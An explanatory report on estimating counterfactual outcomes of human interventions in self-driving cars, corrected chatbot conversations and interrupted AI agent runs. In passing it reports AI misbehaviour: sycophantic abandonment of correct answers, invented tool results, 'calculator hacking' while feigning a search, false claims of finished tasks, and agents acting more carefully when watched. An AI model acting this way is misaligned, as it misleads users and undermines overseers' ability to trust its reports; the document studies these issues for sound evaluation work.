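This check tends to overstate the simulation's accuracy. On undisturbed stretches, the simulated car stays close to the path where the sensors made their recordings, and the other drivers were responding to the software's own driving. Neither is true after a takeover. Undisturbed stretches also tend to be calmer than the moments when safety drivers step in.

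Developers can check such a simulation more strictly on a test track. They can stage the same scene twice, for example with a dummy car pulling out, and have a safety driver take over only in the first run. They can then simulate how the first run would have continued without the takeover and compare the result with what the software did in the second. This check leaves out how ordinary drivers respond, which developers can observe only on public roads, for example after they remove the safety driver.

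### Reconstructing crashes between human drivers

Waymo has used similar simulations to study whether its software would have avoided crashes that involved only human drivers. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, examines fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before impact in 72 of these crashes, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software.

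| Driver replaced by the software | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected manoeuvre led to the crash | 52 | Avoided the crash in all of them |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | Avoided 82%, made 10% less severe and left 8% about the same |

In all the crashes that stayed about the same, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row depends partly on where the simulation starts. If a driver ran a red light and the simulation puts the software in control early enough to stop at the light, the software avoids the crash without any emergency manoeuvre. The cases in the second row are more like a disengagement, because the software has to cope with another person's mistake.

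These reconstructions start from weaker evidence than Waymo's disengagement simulations. No self-driving car had recorded the scene with its sensors, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that simulating each crash once from police reports alone is difficult.

Zhou had video of each crash and estimated a car's speed by counting the frames it took to pass between two landmarks. A car that covers 15 metres in 25 frames, at 25 frames per second, is travelling at 15 metres per second. If the investigator counts 23 frames by mistake, the estimate rises to 16.3 metres per second. In the braking example, with both cars at that speed and a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, the second car would travel 20.4 metres before braking, and the cars would touch instead of missing each other.

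One way to deal with such uncertainty is to simulate many versions of the event. From the reconstructed rear-end crashes, Zhou derived ranges for the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's braking, and combined these into 60,480 scenarios. An investigator could similarly vary the uncertain details of one takeover and count how many versions end in contact, but would have to weight each version by how likely it is. Zhou deliberately searched for dangerous combinations, so the share of scenarios that ended in a crash doesn't show how often Apollo would crash on a real road.

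### What California requires companies to report

Under rules from 2018, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements every year. For a car with a test driver, an event counted as a disengagement under the old definition if the technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take over immediately (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Whether safety required a takeover depends on what would have happened without one, so companies had to make a counterfactual judgement, though they didn't have to run a simulation.

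Companies' answers depended heavily on how they interpreted the definition. Waymo reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles in California for 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020). Its cars in Arizona left automated mode at least once every 210 miles that year, by the rough calculation above. The roads were different, but most of the gap is probably because the Arizona figures include every routine switch to manual driving. The measure also made a company look worse if its safety drivers took over early out of caution. Several companies publicly questioned the measure's value.

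California ended these reports with new rules dated 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports gave it no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The new rules require several narrower reports, most of which became compulsory 120 days later. A takeover can still affect what appears in them.

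| Report | What a company must report | Effect of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Takeovers from software that is working normally don't count |
| Hard braking | In testing, the software brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | If the driver takes over and brakes first, there is nothing to report |
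| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | None, since there is no safety driver |
| Collision | A crash that federal rules require companies to report | If the driver prevents the crash, there is nothing to report |

The California DMV's rules mention counterfactual simulation only to stop companies from using it to justify not reporting a failure. Companies must report every system failure that led to a takeover, "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes", even if their own simulators showed that the car would have been fine. This also keeps the counts from depending on how often each company's simulator predicts a safe outcome.

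California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has fields for the permit, date, time, location and causes of each failure, but none for what would have happened if no human had intervened. The DMV can request more data, including the car's speed and the software's steering and braking commands during the 30 seconds before the event. Those records would help establish what the software was about to do. Waymo's method also needs sensor recordings from after the takeover, which the rules don't list. The DMV could probably request them, or a simulation, because its list of possible requests is open-ended.

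The narrower definition may exclude many of the takeovers that matter most for estimating a crash rate. In nearly all of Waymo's 47 contacts, another road user had broken a rule or driven badly. In many of the simulated contacts, the Waymo software detected the danger and braked, but too late or too weakly to avoid contact. If such braking doesn't count as a malfunction, the new system-failure reports would omit the takeovers that prevented those contacts.

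The same difference applies to permits for commercial service. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying to deploy cars that still need a human ready to take over must submit its system failures from the previous 12 months. For cars that need no human driver, it must submit immobilisations instead, along with mileage, collisions and hard braking. The DMV should already have the failures from any testing with a driver, because companies report them monthly.

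A company that wants to change the terms of its deployment permit, for example to cover a new area, must update its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It can support that argument with data from road tests or virtual simulation. This evidence could include simulated disengagements, but the rules don't require them.

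## Estimating the uncorrected course of a chat transcript

A chatbot acts mostly through text, so a saved conversation often contains nearly everything needed to restart it. It is harder to predict how the user would have replied without the correction, because the user reacted only to the corrected conversation. Companies also train chatbots on corrections, so the version that made a mistake may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

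### How corrections become training data

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots on people's judgements. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), so if A scores one point higher than B, people have a 73% chance of preferring it. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score higher.

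A correction can supply the same kind of comparison with no extra effort. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes logs that contain the conversation, the AI's reply and the user's edit. A developer can treat the edited reply as the preferred one, or train the model to write the edited reply directly.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) split each conversation into the history *x*, the AI's reply *y* and the user's next message *o*. They compare how likely the model is to write *y* given *x* alone and given both *x* and *o*. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The words after "YES" become less likely when the complaint is included, and training makes them less likely in future even without a complaint.

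To estimate the uncorrected course, an investigator needs replies based on *x* alone. If any trace of *o* remains, for example in a saved summary, the model will reply with hindsight.

### Four kinds of corrected transcript

| What happened | What the investigator has to infer | Prefix to continue from | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rejected a reply, and the log kept it | How the user would have responded to it, and everything after | Up to and including the rejected reply | The one that wrote the reply |
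| Someone edited or overwrote a reply | The same, plus the original reply if the log did not keep it | Up to the original reply, or the message before it if the original is lost | The one that wrote the reply |
| The user objected and the AI changed course | What the user would have said instead, and everything after | Up to and including the reply the user objected to | The one that wrote the reply |
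| The developer has since trained the AI on the correction | The same as in whichever of the other rows applies | The same as in that row | The one from before that training |

An edited reply is a poor guide to what the AI would have written. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from 30,000 medical appointments, which an AI product already in use had drafted from recordings and doctors had then edited. Some of the researchers work for Abridge, which makes this kind of software. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained something the AI's input didn't support, such as a test result it had never received. However many times an investigator regenerates such a note, that result will appear only if the AI makes it up.

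When the user objects, the user is the overseer, and "if the user had not objected" can mean either that the user never noticed the mistake or that the user noticed it and said nothing. A user who never noticed might act on the mistake, while one who noticed might look elsewhere for the answer. The investigator has to choose one meaning before simulating anything.

The AI's change of course is also weak evidence that its first reply was wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested how often models gave up correct answers under pressure. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held only loosely. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer, they switched in 61% to 100% of cases. Models that had not yet been through the later stages of training, which often include RLHF, mostly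 kept their answers when asked "Are you sure?"

Pressure can also improve answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have enough space to finish reasoning, objections lead them to correct mistakes more often than to abandon right answers. However, *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models over several turns, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they often told users what they wanted to hear.

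If the developer has already trained on the correction, the current model may no longer make the mistake. If the company with 1,000 agent runs had trained on its 100 interventions and halved the chance of harm in those situations, replays with the new model would give an *h* of about 15 instead of 30. Training can also add errors. In experiments with partly artificial edits, Jeong and colleagues found that training on everything doctors had changed made models write more unsupported statements.

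Using a different company's model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. If the original version is no longer available, the investigator can use the closest earlier one, but should report the result as an estimate for that earlier version.

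### A refund promised in two days

Suppose the log of the earlier refund conversation, in which a support worker changed a chatbot's "two days" to "ten", contains nine items:

| Item in the log | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| 1. The company's instructions, which mention that staff check replies | Keep, unless the question is how the chatbot behaves when it expects no check |
| 2. The customer's question about the refund for a returned coat | Keep |
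| 3. The order record, which shows that the coat arrived on Monday | Keep |
| 4. The chatbot's draft, which promises the money in two days | Restore as the reply the customer received |
| 5. The worker's version, which says ten days | Remove |
| 6. The worker's note that the bank has become slower | Remove |
| 7. The customer's answer that ten days is too late to pay the rent | Remove |
| 8. The chatbot's apology and offer of store credit | Remove |
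| 9. A summary in the chatbot's memory that mentions a ten-day wait | Remove, and restore the memory as it was before |

The continuation starts with a simulated customer's response to the draft. Item 7 has to be removed because the customer was reacting to the worker's edit. But the rent was due whether or not the worker stepped in, so the simulated customer should know about it. They shouldn't know that refunds take ten days, or they might question a promise that the real customer would have believed.

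The customer might thank the chatbot and leave, then come back on the third day to ask where the money is. An investigator who stops after the thank-you message would conclude that the mistake did no harm. To simulate the customer's return, the investigator has to give the chatbot a later date and an order record that still shows no payment.

If the software had not kept the draft, the investigator would have to regenerate it from items 1 to 3, and could use the edit as evidence of what it said. Suppose that of 20 regenerated replies, 14 promise two days, 4 give no date and 2 say ten days. If the log shows that the worker corrected the date, the 2 that say ten days can't match the draft, because they would have needed no correction. The investigator would continue from the other 18, and might give less weight to the 4 without a date if the worker rarely adds one.

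### How well regenerated replies match real ones

The best measured test of regenerating replies from real conversations is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, part of the June 2026 study that also tested simulated tools for coding agents. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with one GPT-5-series model, cut each off after a random user message, and had the next model write the reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, in its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

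Over three releases, this gave 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a 1.5-fold median error, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The forecasts for the first two releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

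The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next, and rare ones rare. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The simulation didn't beat that assumption in the researchers' main statistical test either.

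The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed between models. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was. For example, the previous model misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207.

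The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. This separates two sources of error:

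forecast / real rate = (rate on the old model's prefixes / rate on its own prefixes) × (rate on its own prefixes / real rate)

The first fraction is the *prefix error*, which arises because people have different conversations with the new model. The second is the *environment error*. Here the model and the kind of conversation are the same as in real use, so any difference beyond chance must come from how the researchers ran the model.

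Without environment error, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the calculator-hacking error, leaving a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since fixed.

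An investigator who continues a corrected conversation with the original model has no prefix error, because the prefix comes from the real transcript. The environment error remains, and it caused the worst forecasts. To measure it, the investigator can regenerate a sample of replies that nobody corrected and compare the rate of mistakes in the new replies with the rate in the recorded ones.

Prefix error is larger for an outsider without access to a company's logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as errors for the other kinds.

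These results don't show how accurate the method is for corrected conversations. The researchers sampled ordinary turns, but users choose which replies to correct, sometimes for reasons that aren't in the log. If users object to one reply in 100, the simulation could be badly wrong about those replies without much effect on the overall rates.

The study also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so it didn't test how users would respond or what the AI would do next. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts covered only how often single replies go wrong, whereas the harm in the refund example depends on what happens three days later.

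The sample left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so it contained few conversations like the one about the refund. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### When a human wrote some of the AI's lines

Sometimes the prefix has to include text that a human wrote in the AI's name. For example, if a worker edited several replies and the question is only about the last edit, the earlier edits have to stay because they appeared in the chatbot's context as its own words.

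Models don't treat text they didn't write quite like their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five openly available models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain about the next token when reading its own replies. Continuations may therefore vary more after a human edit, though changing one word is a much smaller change than substituting another model's whole reply.

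A model may also return to its usual position. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted a reply in the model's name that argued for the other option, and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but answered no when asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. In just 4%, it noticed the inserted reply but still chose the option it argued for.

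Models returned to their usual answer far more often when the inserted reply disagreed with it than when it agreed. In the refund conversation, the chatbot might therefore promise two days again a few messages after the worker wrote ten. A replay should reproduce this, as long as the model receives exactly the original text. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, software had added hidden tags to the inserted messages, and removing the tags changed how often models recognised the text as someone else's. These tags don't appear in the visible conversation, so investigators need to check the raw request.

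Human edits can also improve the replies that follow. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of chatbots that use tools, gives each model a history of ideal replies and scores its next one. According to the paper, models may imitate that history, which would inflate their scores on later turns. Uncorrected replies in an edited conversation may likewise be better than what the AI would have written alone. To estimate how the conversation would have gone without human help, the investigator has to restart it from before the first edit.

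Earlier replies don't always matter this much. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged. The final answer's average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and a 15% chance of improvement each time would produce about 62%. Some of the improvement came from regenerating the later replies, although a comparison on one model confirmed that the edits themselves helped.

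### Whether simulated users respond like real ones

Li and colleagues kept the users' original messages, so their results leave out how users would have reacted to different replies. Keeping the original messages wouldn't work in the refund conversation, because a complaint about ten days makes no sense after a promise of two. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that even a short recorded answer, such as "yes" or "that one", can become incoherent once the AI asks a different question.

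The usual solution is to have another language model play the user. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model, if it improvised freely, could drift from its assigned situation or reveal facts too early. In their design, fixed rules decide what the user does next, such as correcting the AI or supplying a missing detail, and the language model only words the message. This would also make it easier to withhold the ten-day figure from the simulated customer.

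Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The same AI agent served both groups and completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which mostly gave all the necessary details at once and rarely showed impatience. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The people were acting, so customers with their own money at stake might be even more difficult.

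These differences can push the estimate of harm either way. A customer who gives every detail at the start prevents some mistakes, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if the customer never objects, because a real person would have caught some of the mistakes. Without the worker, the customer is the only person who might notice an error, so the estimate depends heavily on how often customers object.

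*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found errors in both directions, in a comparison of simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

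Training a simulator on real users' messages may help. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations. Most gave far more positive feedback than real users did. UserLM, the one trained on real messages, was much closer, but it had an advantage because its training data and some of the real conversations both came from WildChat. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while the best simulator scored 76 and people compared with one another scored about 93. Zhou and colleagues attributed UserLM's trouble to difficulty following the detailed instructions for each role.

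More information about the user may help too. Zhou and colleagues cite *SimulatorArena* (2025) as evidence that simulators given a user profile agree better with human ratings. But telling a simulator how people behave may not help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Some results depend more than others on which simulator is used. In *FIGS*, the rate at which models told users what they wanted to hear was stable across three simulators, but the rate of overly cold replies rose with stronger simulators. An investigator can run the same continuation with several simulators to see whether the estimate changes, though this may miss a bias they all share, such as being too agreeable.

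Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a smaller set of conversations with people. For the refund example, an investigator could show volunteers the conversation up to the two-day promise and ask them to continue as the customer. The investigator could then compare how often the volunteers and the simulated customers question the promise or come back on the third day.

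## Estimating rates from the runs that were left alone

A company can't always rerun its AI, because the provider may have withdrawn the model or the log may lack the files the agent was working on. But the company with 1,000 agent runs still has the 900 that nobody interrupted, and some of those probably looked much like the 100 that the overseer stopped. It can use the outcomes of those similar runs to estimate how the interrupted ones would have ended.

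Medical researchers have the same problem when they try to predict a patient's risk without treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) explain in *Treatment Drop-in* that some patients in the records begin treatment after the time of the prediction but before the outcome.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, describe a two-step correction. The first step, *artificial censoring*, ends each patient's record when treatment begins, even if the hospital kept recording, because anything recorded later describes the patient's course under treatment. The second, *inverse-probability weighting*, gives extra weight to similar patients who stayed untreated, so that they also represent the patients whose records ended early. For an AI agent, the record ends at the overseer's first intervention.

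Keogh and van Geloven used this method to check a model built from the records of 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. The model estimated the average risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The risks estimated from the weighted records were within about 6% of those figures.

### Two groups of runs

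Suppose the company sorts its 1,000 runs by risk, using something the log recorded before any intervention, such as whether the agent could change live systems. It finds 800 low-risk runs and 200 high-risk ones. The overseer interrupted 40 of the low-risk runs (5%) and 60 of the high-risk runs (30%).

The 140 uninterrupted high-risk runs have to represent all 200 high-risk runs, so each counts as 200/140, or about 1.43 runs. That weight is 1 divided by the probability that a high-risk run stays uninterrupted, which is 0.7. Each uninterrupted low-risk run counts as 1/0.95, or about 1.05 runs.

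| Group | Runs | Interrupted | Uninterrupted | Harmful, of the uninterrupted | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 40 | 760 | 4 | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| High risk | 200 | 60 | 140 | 14 | 1.43 | 20.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 18 | | 24.2 |

The weighted estimate of the harm rate is 2.4%, compared with 2.0% if the company drops the interrupted runs. Dropping them makes the rate too low because only 16% of the remaining runs are high-risk, compared with 20% of the original 1,000. A rate of 2.4% implies about 24 harmful runs in the original 1,000. The log contains 18, so about 6 of the 100 interrupted runs would have been harmful if left alone.

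For a general formula, let *X*ᵢ be the recorded history of run *i*. *A*ᵢ is 1 if the overseer interrupted the run and 0 otherwise, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the run ended in harm. The probability that the overseer interrupts a run with history *X* is *e*(*X*). With *n* runs, the estimate is

harm rate = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ) *Y*ᵢ / (1 − *e*(*X*ᵢ))

Only a share 1 − *e*(*X*) of the runs with history *X* stays in the sum, and dividing by that share scales the total back up. The result is right on average if, among runs with the same recorded history, those left alone are as dangerous as those where the overseer intervened.

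### Runs with many steps

In a long run, the overseer decides at every step whether to intervene. Let *H*ₜ be the recorded history up to step *t*, and *e*(*H*ₜ) the probability of an intervention at that step if there has been none before. The probability of getting through *T* steps is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, so the weight is

*W* = 1 / [(1 − *e*(*H*₁)) × (1 − *e*(*H*₂)) × … × (1 − *e*(*H*_T))]

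If a run does harm at step 12, the product stops there, because no later intervention can change whether harm occurred. To estimate the probabilities, an analyst can make each step of each run a row of data and fit a model that predicts whether the overseer intervened at that step.

*On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (Morzywołek, Steen and colleagues, 2022) uses such weights to study when doctors should start dialysis in intensive care. In its worked example, a patient had a 13% chance of starting dialysis on the first day and an 11% chance on the second. The doctors waited both times, so the patient counts as 1/(0.87 × 0.89), or about 1.3 patients. On the third day, the patient's blood pH fell to 7.19 and the doctors began dialysis.

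The doctors would have waited under the rule "start when the pH falls below 7.1", so the analyst ends the patient's record on the third day. The record continues under the rule "start below 7.2", because the doctors did what that rule prescribes. A company could reuse one log in the same way to compare several oversight rules, such as never intervening and intervening only before deletions.

The history used for adjustment has to be updated as the run proceeds. In medical studies, ending records at treatment and adjusting only for what doctors knew at the start is valid if later changes in a patient's condition didn't affect the decision to treat. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, consider this a strong and often implausible assumption. Likewise, the original task rarely explains why an overseer stopped an agent at step 40, but failed commands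 at steps 37 to 39 might.

The history must exclude information from after an intervention. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 on a new drug. A model that uses both the drug and the lower pressure counts the drug's benefit twice. Similarly, a risk score computed after an overseer repairs a file is too low for the run as it would have gone without the repair. Ending the record at the first intervention avoids this problem.

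### What has to be true

The method depends on three assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning for agent runs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Overseers sometimes let every kind of case continue | They stop every command that touches a live database |
| No hidden confounding | Among runs with the same recorded history, the overseer's decision says nothing more about how the run would have ended | A colleague has told the overseer, outside the log, that the backup is broken |
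| Consistency | An uninterrupted run in the log ended as it would have under the rule of never intervening | The agent takes more care because it expects someone to be watching |

Overlap only has to hold in one direction. If overseers never stop an agent from reading a file, those runs have a weight of 1 and cause no problems.

Van Geloven and colleagues give a medical example of the consistency failure, in which patients take fewer risks once they know no treatment is available. Likewise, if the agents in the log expected to be watched, weighting can't turn the 2.4% into an estimate for agents that know the overseer is gone.

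Sawarni and colleagues also require that an intervention in one run not affect another, a condition that is easy to miss with agents. If an overseer repairs a shared configuration file during one run, later runs may go well because of that repair, even though the log lists them as uninterrupted.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, tested weighting on simulated groups of 1,000 patients. Dropping the treated patients gave correct results only when treatment was assigned at random. Weighting also worked when higher-risk patients were moderately more likely to be treated. It failed when an unrecorded factor affected both treatment and outcome, or when some patients had almost no chance of going untreated.

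When an assumption fails, weighting may still be better than dropping cases. Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke their assumptions in one set of simulations, and weighting gave less biased results than using the untreated patients alone in 58 of 64 comparisons.

In real data, nobody knows the right answer. Van Geloven and colleagues studied 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. They estimated that a 50-year-old had a 43% risk of dying within ten years with transplants available as usual. They then estimated the risk without transplants using four methods, two of which used weights, and got 59% to 62%. The weights relied on only three measurements that changed over time (other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium), so the close agreement doesn't show that they removed all the confounding.

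### Six harms or thirty

Weighting implies that about 6 of the company's interrupted runs would have ended in harm, whereas the assumed replay result was 30. Chance in the uninterrupted runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Of the 140 high-risk runs that were left alone, 14 ended in harm, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 16% for the high-risk harm rate. That range implies roughly 3 to 10 harms among the 60 high-risk runs that the overseer stopped.

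If the replays are right, the interrupted runs would have been about five times as likely to cause harm without the intervention as uninterrupted runs in the same risk group. This is quite possible because the overseer could read each command, while the two risk groups are based only on whether the agent could change live systems.

The missing detail may be in the log already. Suppose the log also shows whether the agent had ignored an instruction earlier in the run, and the company splits the high-risk group accordingly:

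| High-risk runs | Runs | Interrupted | Uninterrupted | Harmful, of the uninterrupted | Expected harms among the interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ignored an instruction | 60 | 45 | 15 | 9 (60%) | 27.0 |
| Had not | 140 | 15 | 125 | 5 (4%) | 0.6 |

With the low-risk runs included, the estimate of *h* from the same 1,000 runs is about 28 instead of 6. It is much less certain, because most of it depends on 15 uninterrupted runs. The 95% interval for their harm rate is 32% to 84%, which would mean about 15 to 38 harms among the 45 interrupted runs.

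Sawarni and colleagues found that grouping tools broadly hid differences between them in their experiments. When a second model reviewed an agent's use of tools for time and calculations, the agent's score rose by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the timestamp-building tool in that group, the gain was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6).

If finer groups don't close the gap, the overseer may have acted on something that isn't in the log. The replays could also be wrong, perhaps because the agent noticed that its tools were simulated and stopped being careful. Or the two methods may have measured different things. If the investigator deleted the sentence about the reviewer before replaying the runs, the 30 came from agents that hadn't been told about the reviewer, while the 6 came from agents that had. The company should check this first, since that only requires comparing the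 two sets of instructions.

Without replays, the company would have only the estimate of 6, which is too low if overseers tend to stop the more dangerous runs within each group.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

*Outcome regression* models the harm instead of the overseer. The analyst uses the uninterrupted runs to fit a function *m*(*X*), the predicted probability of harm for a run with history *X* that nobody interrupts. The estimate is the average prediction over all runs, including the interrupted ones:

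harm rate = (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*X*ᵢ)

With only the original two groups, this again gives 24.2 harms. The methods can give different answers when the histories are more detailed and each model has to generalise. Regression avoids large weights, so its results vary less. However, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) warns that regression's bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

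A *doubly robust* estimator, also known as augmented inverse-probability weighting, uses both models. It starts with the predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors in the uninterrupted runs:

harm rate = (1/*n*) Σ [ *m*(*X*ᵢ) + (1 − *A*ᵢ)/(1 − *e*(*X*ᵢ)) × (*Y*ᵢ − *m*(*X*ᵢ)) ]

Suppose the model of harm is poor and predicts a 2% chance of harm for every run, which makes 20 harms in all. It predicts 15.2 harms among the uninterrupted low-risk runs, where there were 4. The difference of 11.2, multiplied by the weight of 1.05, lowers the total by 11.8. Among the uninterrupted high-risk runs, it predicts 2.8 harms where there were 14. The difference is again 11.2, and multiplying it by the weight of 1.43 raises the total by 16. The corrected total is 24.2.

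| Model of harm | Model of the overseer | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for each group | Correct for each group | 24.2 |
| 2% for every run | Correct for each group | 24.2 |
| Correct for each group | 10% chance of interruption for every run | 24.2 |
| 2% for every run | 10% chance of interruption for every run | 20.0 |

Only one of the two models therefore has to be correct given the recorded history. But if the overseer relied on information that nobody recorded, both models lack it, and the estimator could still give 24.2 when the true number was 48.

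### Off-policy evaluation

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, have a more general version of the problem. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one decision rule, or policy, would do from data collected under another. Let *g* be the overseer's rule when the log was made and π the rule of interest. *Importance sampling* weights each run by how likely π would have been to make the same decisions, relative to *g*:

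harm rate = (1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ × [π(*A*₁ | *H*₁)/*g*(*A*₁ | *H*₁)] × … × [π(*A*_T | *H*_T)/*g*(*A*_T | *H*_T)]

If π is the rule of never intervening, the product is zero for any run with an intervention and equals the inverse-probability weight *W* for every other run.

Jiang and Li note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the overseer has the same chance *e* of intervening at each of *T* steps. A run then has a weight of 1/(1 − *e*)ᵀ if it gets through uninterrupted and zero if it doesn't. The average weight is always 1, but its variance is 1/(1 − *e*)ᵀ − 1, because fewer and fewer runs carry all the weight. With a 5% chance of intervention at each step, 1,000 runs would give:

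| Steps | Runs expected to be uninterrupted | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 599 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 77 | 13 |
| 100 | 6 | 169 |
| 200 | Probably none | About 28,500 |

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, newer users interrupted about 5% of turns, so weighting could work for short sessions with such users but not for very long ones. Weighting is easier for the company in the example because its overseer interrupted 30% of high-risk runs at some point, which keeps the average weight at 1.43 no matter how many steps the runs had.

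Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to many steps. For the rule of never intervening, and with harm at the end as the only outcome, their formula becomes

*D*ₜ = *m*(*H*ₜ) + (1 − *A*ₜ)/(1 − *e*(*H*ₜ)) × (*D*ₜ₊₁ − *m*(*H*ₜ))

The calculation starts at the end of the run, where *D* equals *Y*, and works backwards. When the overseer intervenes at step *t*, the second part is zero and *D*ₜ is the predicted chance of harm from that prefix. An interrupted run therefore still contributes the information logged up to the intervention. Good predictions reduce the variance, but they can't remove the part that comes from chance in the world, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of a file.

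Importance sampling becomes far less practical when the AI changes, as when a company estimates a new model's harm rate from an older model's log. Each reply's weight is then the product, over all its tokens, of the new model's probability divided by the old model's. For a 500-token reply, the weight is about 0.007 if the new model's probability for each token is 1% lower than the old model's, and about 145 if it is 1% higher.

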